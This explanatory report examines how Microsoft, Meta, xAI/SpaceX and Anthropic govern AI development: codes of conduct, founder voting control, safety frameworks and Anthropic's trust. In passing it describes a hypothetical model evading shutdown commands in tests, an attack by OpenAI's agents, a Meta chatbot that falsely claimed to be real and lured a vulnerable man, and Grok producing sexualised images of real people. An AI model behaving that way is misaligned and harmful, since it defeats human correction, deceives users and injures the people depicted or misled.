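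### Microsoft AI and the code of conduct

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Executive Vows To Halt AI Work If It Imperils Humanity*. Microsoft had accepted this limit in return for OpenAI's latest products. After a new agreement lifted the limit, Mustafa Suleyman set up a superintelligence team. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had joined Microsoft in 2024 to run Microsoft AI, the division for consumer products such as Copilot.

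*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Suleyman kept those products at first. According to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026), Microsoft moved him in 2026 to concentrate on models and promoted a former Snap executive in a reorganisation of Copilot. Google, by contrast, put its Gemini researchers and the Gemini app under one executive. Suleyman is now less directly responsible for a product that needs a new model by a certain date, but he still has to show that Microsoft can build models as good as OpenAI's.

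Microsoft also loses a possible objector when it builds its own models. When a model came from OpenAI, people there could warn Microsoft against a launch, even if Microsoft ignored them. Microsoft makes the entire decision itself for a model such as MAI-Thinking-1, which it released as a public preview in August 2026.

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027. Its four limits forbid a model to resist correction or shutdown, expand its task without permission, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. It also states that Microsoft's AI is not conscious and has no claim to rights, which removes one possible argument against switching a model off.

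For six weeks, Microsoft invited comments on its draft code of conduct, including on unsettled questions such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. Suleyman said the company would then use the code to train its models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. He called the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "a warning shot". *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reported that he also wants the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, including by telling third parties how capable their models are.

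The code tells a model what to do when a person tries to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this the right rule for the model but ask who has the power to stop it and who decides to use that power. The first candidate is Suleyman, who promised in December 2025 that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that could "run away from us". He is well placed to keep that promise because he would hear about a problem early and could halt the work himself. But he would also be judging his own team's model, after years in which the contract had kept Microsoft from competing.

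The Executive Officers are more independent of Suleyman's team, and the safety framework commits Microsoft to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. But their decision depends on the risk ratings, which are the weakest part of the framework. The framework defines four levels of risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work. In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control, which includes models that people can no longer reliably shut down, but it was still researching how to test for this risk and how much of it to accept.

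Suppose a new Microsoft model evades a shutdown command in 6 of 300 test runs. Under the code this is a failure, but the framework as it stood in February had no threshold for deciding whether the failure was serious enough to block a release. Suleyman might decide to retrain the model and continue. Crampton's office could advise against it, and a worried engineer could use the company's anonymous reporting channel, with a promise of protection from retaliation. If they disagreed with Suleyman, the decision would probably go to the Executive Officers or Nadella. The board committee would hear about it only if one of them or an internal auditor raised it.

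Microsoft has a commercial reason to enforce the code. Albergotti points out that Microsoft's business customers want AI they can control, because unpredictable behaviour makes the software hard to use for important work. A model that ignored a shutdown command in a customer's office would badly hurt sales. This incentive is weaker for faults that appear only in Microsoft's own tests, where customers cannot see them.

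## Meta and xAI, where a founder holds control

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls enough votes to choose the directors who supervise him. So does Elon Musk at SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired xAI in February 2026. No one at Microsoft has that power, and Alphabet's founders have it only when they agree with each other.

### How the votes add up

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. In April 2026 there were about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, and Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). That gave him about 13.5% of all shares but 60.8% of the votes, enough to defeat any shareholder proposal.

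Outside shareholders made ten proposals for Meta's annual meeting in May 2026. One would have changed the dual-class structure, and another asked Meta to report on linking executives' pay to child safety. Barchart (2026) reported that the board opposed all ten and shareholders rejected them. A further proposal asked Meta to publish the results by class of share, which would show how investors other than Zuckerberg had voted. Meta's board called this disclosure unnecessary, but Railpen, a British pension investor, said in its *Pre-declaration* (2026) that it expects it from dual-class companies.

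SpaceX also has Class B shares with ten votes each. Musk held 12.3% of its Class A shares and 93.6% of its Class B shares in May 2026, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). The company's planned sale of shares to the public would reduce these figures somewhat. Musk already controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI.

| | Zuckerberg at Meta | Musk at SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
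| Share of votes | 60.8% | 85.1% before the public share sale |
| Who elects the directors | All shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg | Class B shareholders elect a majority and all shareholders elect the rest, so in effect Musk |
| Who can dismiss him as chief executive | The board | Only Class B shareholders, so in effect Musk |
| Rules on independent directors | Meta follows them voluntarily | SpaceX intends to use some of the exemptions open to controlled companies |

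SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's rules on elections and exemptions. Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself, as investors complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026).

### What a director can do

Meta's directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then vote them out and have a new board reappoint him. In practice they have to rely on milder measures. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, can call a board meeting, put an item on its agenda and gather the independent directors without managers present. Any director can ask for a report, have an objection recorded in the minutes, or resign and explain why. A public resignation would embarrass Zuckerberg, but he would have the final say over who filled the seat.

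The duty of oversight gives directors a personal reason to ask about risks. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders over privacy failures that included the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. The case may lead directors to insist on seeing a risk report even when the chief executive would prefer to skip it.

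Meta classifies every director except Zuckerberg as independent under the stock exchange's rules, but some have had close business ties to him or to Meta. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that nominates directors, was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation from 2017 to 2019. Hock Tan, who left the board in May 2026, runs the chip company Broadcom, which received about $2.3 billion from Meta in 2025.

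A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, gave some of Meta's directors more protection. Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case, and the settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors. The commission said that removing a member would take a supermajority of the board. Today only the independent nominating committee can recommend adding or removing members of the audit and privacy committee, which took over this work in 2025.

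That committee also oversees whether Meta's products comply with the rules on generative AI and young people's well-being. It is therefore the closest thing Meta has to a board safety committee, but it has no publicly known power to stop a release. It met five times in the second half of 2025.

SpaceX's directors have less power over Musk because they cannot dismiss him. International Business Times UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists the company's chief financial officer, who works for Musk, among the directors, along with several venture capitalists and a Google executive.

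### The chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It was more than 200 pages long and set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles.

The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's looks, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A chatbot could also argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, give false medical information, or invent a story about a living person if it added a disclaimer.

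Meta's rules did not prohibit its chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing a meeting. In March 2025 a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairment died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, which had assured him it was real and given him an address. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Staff from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering departments, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been there. Reviewers may have approved a long document without noticing some of its examples. Either way, the rules went through review, unlike in the Microsoft case in India, where a product team avoided it.

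Meta removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. It did not change other passages Reuters had raised, including those on false information and romance with adults, and it declined to release the new version. The Decoder reported that Meta then changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls.

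### Decisions that reached Zuckerberg

The document does not show whether Zuckerberg knew about the rules. More evidence about his role comes from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, alleging that Meta had failed to protect children from sexual material and propositions on Facebook and Instagram. Internal messages from the case became public on January 26, 2026. Reuters reported that, according to the messages, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

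The safety staff's recorded objections are partly about a different product, romantic chatbots that portrayed minors for adult users. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think creating and marketing them was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to block adults from making them. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet that drew on *The Guardian*'s reporting, quotes both messages. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, which it also quotes, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present the issue in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

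Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors, but according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, he rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The state's lawyers did choose which documents to file, and the employee was repeating what others had said about Zuckerberg. Still, the messages suggest that the question of parental controls went to the chief executive, and that Meta's most senior child-safety staff could only advise him.

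Two people familiar with the meetings told Reuters that Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for launching chatbot companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made them boring. Meta did not comment. If the account is accurate, managers had a strong reason to loosen the rules even without a specific order from him.

New Mexico later won a $375 million jury verdict and a further $567 million award to remedy the harm. The case was about Facebook and Instagram more broadly, so it does not show who made the decisions on chatbots.

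#### A limit on stopping scam advertisements

Internal documents on fraudulent advertising also mention Zuckerberg. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble efforts against scams worldwide. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had done.

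According to another document, the staff who vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the greatest legal risk. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it did work as a limit, the team could block any one advertiser but only a small fraction of the scam advertising.

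### Automated reviews and a new AI laboratory

Human risk assessors at Meta used to approve changes to its apps before release. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

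Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still examine new or complex problems. This could be an improvement if it frees experts from routine cases. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The system also relies on answers from the people who want to launch, a weakness it shares with Microsoft's. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that automated controls had reduced the need for those jobs.

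Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI development in 2025. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined AI research, model-building and AI products. In October he cut about 600 jobs there, telling staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. He was probably right, but people may have used some of those conversations to raise objections.

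Meta's safety framework does little to clarify who would settle such an objection. In the February 2025 version, Meta promised not to release a model it rated high-risk until safeguards had reduced the danger, and to stop developing one it rated critical. It left the review of these ratings to unnamed "senior-level decision-makers", so outsiders cannot tell whether Wang may approve his own laboratory's model or whether the decision goes to Zuckerberg. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not the kind of harm that companion chatbots could do to teenagers.

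### The $17 billion settlement

On August 26, 2026, a federal judge in California approved a settlement between Meta and a coalition of states that had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* confirmed the deal from a court filing. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and would pay the widely reported maximum of $17.1 billion only if certain conditions are met, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026). The lower amount averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

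The settlement takes some decisions away from everyone at Meta, including Zuckerberg. For the first five years, Meta must by default limit teenagers to two hours a day on its platforms and keep them off between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of the states, will check compliance and can take concerns directly to that committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to fix it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding, according to Tech Policy Press.

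The auditor gives the states information that does not have to go through Meta's managers first. *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a Meta compliance executive had argued in May against a court-appointed monitor in the New Mexico case, testifying that one would slow new child-safety features. But the reported terms give the auditor no say over AI model releases, and they leave Zuckerberg's votes and the board unchanged.

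The settlement also ended the trial before Zuckerberg's expected testimony, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). Meta's chief legal officer signed for the company, along with Protti, according to PPC Land (2026).

### xAI's public purpose and safety staff

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment. It gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing the change. According to the Future of Life Institute, it continued to call itself a benefit corporation in its court case against OpenAI until at least May 2025.

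The change probably made little difference to how xAI was run, since Musk controlled it before and after, but it did remove a written purpose that a director or minority shareholder could have cited against him. Yet in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified in 2026 that people building artificial general intelligence should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

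xAI has had very few safety staff. *The Washington Post* reported that the team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. According to CNN, several safety employees, including the head of product safety, left around the end of that year. xAI has not published a reporting line for the rest. In February 2026, when critics noticed that a new organisation chart showed no safety team, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX had no such team either.

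Musk's reply has some merit. A separate safety department can become a formality, as the review of Meta's chatbot rules may have been, and engineers who feel responsible for safety can fix a fault without waiting for that department. But if everyone is responsible, no particular person has to object when the chief executive wants fewer restrictions. Outside regulators also oversee the safety of rockets and cars, whereas in early 2026 an American company could release a chatbot without anyone's permission.

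### The Grok images

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and it also runs inside X, Musk's social network. In August 2025 xAI gave it an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. CNN reported that at a meeting later that year Musk told staff he was unhappy with the restrictions on the generator. The main decisions then came within about three weeks:

1. In late December, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the network with Grok. Users were soon asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted many of the results publicly.
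2. On January 3, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The feature stayed on.
3. On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Other people could still use them in the separate Grok app.
4. On January 14, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing on the network, for subscribers as well. It also promised to block such images in countries where they were illegal.

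The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. Both statements could be true, because an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

Outside pressure grew between the second and fourth decisions. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and California's attorney general announced another on the day of the final restriction. X did not say in its announcements who had made the decisions or whether any safety employee had recommended them. It is not publicly known whether anyone reviewed the editing button before launch. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures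 of people even when told that the subjects had not consented.

Musk controlled both xAI and X, so he could have switched off the image tools on the first day without needing anyone's agreement or risking dismissal by a board over lost revenue. Instead, the restrictions came in stages, and the first made the tools a benefit for paying customers.

### Oversight after the SpaceX merger

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, less than three weeks after the last of these restrictions. Going public requires a company to tell investors about important lawsuits and risks. SpaceX also depends on government contracts and launch licences, so a scandal over Grok could hurt it more than it would have hurt xAI alone. Both give SpaceX's managers reason to monitor Grok more closely.

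None of this gives anyone the power to overrule Musk. SpaceX is not known to have given a board committee the power to stop a Grok release. xAI used to have its own board but is now part of SpaceX, which also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, so SpaceX's part-time directors have less time for any single model.

### Two kinds of record

Meta's public record contains a much larger number of damaging documents than xAI's, partly because Meta employed people whose job was to write such things down. Sinha and Davis put their objections in writing, and a court could later obtain them. Most of what outsiders know about safety discussions at xAI comes from former employees speaking to reporters. The shortage of documents is not evidence that xAI made better decisions.

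Meta's reviewers could not overrule Zuckerberg, and they approved chatbot rules that the company later disowned. But they warned him about AI companions, so he knew the objections when he made his choice. xAI had so few safety staff that Musk may never have heard a comparable warning about the editing button. When one person makes the final decision, the quality of the information that reaches that person matters even more than it does at a company whose board might step in.

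### The case for a founder in charge

Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company accept losses that investors would otherwise punish. Meta's board defends dual-class shares by arguing that they let managers focus on the long term. In 2022 Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. Many chief executives would have lost their jobs, but he kept his, and by the end of 2025 the shares had almost doubled from their level before the fall. But Meta's chosen peer group did much better over the same period, and Railpen argues that any early advantages of dual-class shares fade quickly.

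A founder could use the same freedom to hold back a dangerous model for a year. SpaceX could probably afford that. It lost $4.9 billion in 2025, but it has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That income does not depend on Grok. As at Google, regulators and the public would also know whom to hold responsible.

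There is little evidence that either founder has used his freedom in this way. In 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a speech generator, but withheld it because of the risk of misuse. Voicebox was a research project with little revenue at stake, and Meta did not say whether Zuckerberg was involved. The large losses that Zuckerberg and Musk have accepted came mostly from spending on new products and data centres.

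Voting control also does not protect a founder from competitors. Meta could lose teenage users to TikTok even though Zuckerberg could not be removed over it. When Meta accepted the limits on teenagers' use of its apps, it publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to do the same, and it had made part of its payment depend on comparable obligations for other platforms.

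## Anthropic's trust, its founders and its rules for releasing models

At Meta and SpaceX, one founder can choose the directors who supervise him. Anthropic's seven co-founders together can choose only three of its seven directors, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses the other four. Investors accepted this arrangement when Anthropic went public in November 2026. They paid $83 a share, more than the company had expected to charge, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*.

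### The trust's seats and the founders' votes

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 because it wanted directors who would balance profit against the public interest at what it called "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company. The trust holds one special Class T share, which earns no money but lets the trust elect and remove four directors. At first the trust could fill only one of five board seats, and it gained more as the company raised money.

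The trust has five seats with one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the sitting trustees now choose new ones after consulting the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees as of October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, was one of the original five trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

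The founders' special voting power is much newer. The first draft of the prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, did not include it, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it. Without a majority, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

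This control has no end date and lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If four of the seven left, the other three would keep the share, and any two of them could direct its vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but this would not reduce their power. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of directors with overlapping three-year terms once the founders' share is gone. This makes it harder for anyone to take over the whole board quickly.

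Sources disagree about which directors the trust elected before the share sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, names three as of early October: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist. But in April the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, listed Daniela Amodei among the directors elected by the trust and Liddell among those elected by shareholders. If they were right, the trust-elected majority at that time included the chief executive's sister.

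### Who would have to agree

The trust and the founders have a say over people, and much less over particular decisions. Three examples show how far each can go.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the board | The trust, by replacing its four directors |
| Releasing a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A majority of the board |
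| Changing the safety policy | A majority of the board, after consulting the trust | The trust, by replacing its four directors |

#### Dismissing the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To remove him, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to vote him out, or replace those directors with people who would. The four could then dismiss him even if the other three directors and all the founders objected, since the founders' share has no vote on the trust's seats. While one of those seats is vacant, though, the trust has only three of the six directors and would have to fill the seat first or win over another director.

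Four votes might not have been enough earlier in 2026. The company's charter then allowed a confidential agreement with investors to require extra consent for certain decisions, either from an investor-elected director or from 61% of the board, and four of seven directors make up only 57%. Fried and Reiter thought this rule could, in theory, let the trust's majority block major decisions but not make them. According to loops, the rule was no longer in the charter by October, although the investors' agreement may still contain other restrictions.

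Employees might also reverse a dismissal of Amodei. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees may not need to go that far, because the company planned to issue them Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, employees who wanted Amodei back could join the other founders in a lawful vote against the people who had removed him.

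During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The trust could not yet elect a majority of the board, which made that assurance easier to give.

#### Releasing a model

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, leaves release decisions to management. Staff test what a new model can do and write up the results, and other internal teams comment on them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the version adopted in October 2024, they had to send their decision and the evidence behind it to the board and the trust before going ahead. A rewrite in February 2026 put more weight on regular reports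 about the risks of the company's models, but it did not transfer release decisions to the board.

The Responsible Scaling Officer comes close to having the power to stop a model's training or release, because the job includes approving those decisions. The officer must also tell the board promptly about serious breaches of the policy. But the officer is an employee, and Anthropic has given the job to people with a lot invested in the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held it first, and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over in October 2024. Kaplan also has one of the seven votes over the founders' share, so he would be harder to push aside than an ordinary manager. He kept about 239 million shares and share rights after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 each, they were worth nearly $20 billion before any gifts to charity.

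Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the decision on whether to release a dangerous model. The safety policy supports his reading, because it gives the board information and leaves the decision to two executives. The board could still order them to wait, as the board of any Delaware company could. A worried director would need to persuade a majority of the board before the launch date.

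Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. If Frazier is right that the prospectus does not reserve release decisions for the board, the committee probably has no written power to stop a release either. The trust is even further removed from release decisions. The company must notify it in advance of certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but an ordinary launch does not appear to be one of them. Fried and Reiter put the notice period for major transactions at five days, and the trust cannot veto those transactions.

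A rule that directors must receive the evidence before a release is still worth having, given that OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT from social media. Neither Anthropic's board nor its trust is publicly known to have overruled management on a release, so outsiders can't tell whether either body examines the evidence critically.

### The promise to pause

The policy's best-known commitment, made in 2023, was that Anthropic would stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Fried and Reiter, the company would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released one that was as good or better.

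Kaplan defended the change in an interview with *Time*, arguing that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, because if the most careful company stops alone, it loses the money and advanced models it needs for safety research, and less careful companies take the lead.

But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause regardless of competitors matters only when pausing would hurt the company. OpenAI and Google release models about as capable as Anthropic's, so the new exception could apply much of the time. Every other company could adopt the same exception, and then none of them would have to pause first.

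The change followed the policy's procedure, which requires the board to approve amendments after consulting the trust. The trustees' advice is not public. In January, the month before the change, the trust had only three of its five trustees. The trust could later have replaced directors who voted for the change, but there is no sign that it did. Of the directors in office in April, only Jay Kreps had left by October. He resigned, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

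This is the best available test of whether the trust restrains the company, and the trust did not hold the company to the promise in the policy that was most expensive to keep. The trustees may have considered the matter carefully and agreed with Kaplan. In that case the structure worked as designed, since the trust exists to weigh investors' interests against the public's and does not have to choose caution every time. But outsiders would see the same result if the trustees had objected and the board had ignored them.

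Some critics had stopped trusting Anthropic's assurances well before February. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that its leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the limits of what AI can do, but that it did so with Claude 3 Opus and later models. People can remember impressions differently, but the promise to pause was in writing, and Anthropic withdrew it openly.

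The sharpest public criticism came on November 18, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They presumably agreed that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings, but would disagree about whether it should change its conduct or its warnings.

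The prospectus gives the critics some support. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to build AI that speeds up its own development, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own, although Amodei called in September for the industry to do so.

### The refusal to the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic turned down the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei insisted on keeping restrictions against mass surveillance of Americans and against weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The contract was worth up to $200 million.

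Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The sanctions threatened to cost the company far more than the contract, because they can frighten off private customers who also supply the military.

Amodei could not have known in February how much the refusal would cost. The company turned out to be able to afford it, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. But he accepted a real risk to the business to keep a restriction on how people use the company's models, which is more than most companies in the same position did.

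Kaplan's argument about competitors applied here too, since several of them signed with the Pentagon and Anthropic's refusal did not keep the military from getting advanced AI. Anthropic may have treated the two decisions differently because losing one customer is a limited sacrifice, whereas a pause in training could leave the company behind for good. The decisions also differ because a supplier that refuses a particular use avoids taking part in it, even if another company steps in.

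The dispute shows a good deal about Amodei's priorities but gives little evidence about the checks on him, because nobody had to stop him from doing anything. He was the public face of the refusal, and the company's statements at the time did not mention the trust. If he had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms, the Responsible Scaling Officer could have checked the contract against the safety policy, but that policy deals mainly with catastrophic risks from models. Only the board clearly had the power to overrule him.

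### The case against self-appointed guardians

Critics of bodies like the trust usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that such bodies may also do too much. Investors supply the money but do not choose the people in charge of these bodies, whom Fried and Reiter call guardians and who decide how much profit to give up for the mission. A company can reward managers when profits rise, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot reward guardians for good judgement or penalise them for bad judgement. Guardians may therefore harm both investors and the mission.

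The main evidence comes from the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to give it a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about 20 years the two sides settled their arguments in private. In July 2021 the directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. The announcement led customers to boycott both companies and several American states to sell their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

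Fried and Reiter's second case is the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman. They believe the directors acted at least partly for the sake of OpenAI's mission, and they point out that safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. This example is weaker than the first because WilmerHale's review found that concern about product safety was not the cause, and because ordinary directors can also handle a dismissal badly. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have few cases and do not claim that guardians always fail. Fried has disclosed that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

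Companies controlled by foundations can avoid this conflict if the foundation needs the profits. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey uses its income to run a school, so, like other shareholders, it benefits when the company makes money. Anthropic's trust receives no dividends, and its trustees are supposed to consider people who may never buy anything from the company.

The argument is strongest as a warning to investors. An overcautious trust might cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal of money, but for everyone else too little caution is the more serious mistake, because it could allow a catastrophe that the trust might have prevented. No decision by the ice cream board could have prevented a catastrophe. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society, but they doubt that guardians at only one or two companies would make much difference,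 because competitors would do whatever those companies declined to do. Kaplan gave much the same reason for dropping the promise to pause.

### Whether investors can still remove the trust

Anthropic's founders limited the trust's independence. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who had drafted the arrangement described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch. They think the danger posed by guardians can explain why Anthropic included it, and that it discourages the trust's directors from provoking investors.

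The dates fit that explanation. Anthropic created the structure in June 2023, after the trouble at Ben & Jerry's and before OpenAI's crisis. But the lawyers said only that the failsafe protected stockholders, and did not mention Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter also admit that they do not know why Anthropic, which was only five years old when they wrote, has avoided a public crisis of its own.

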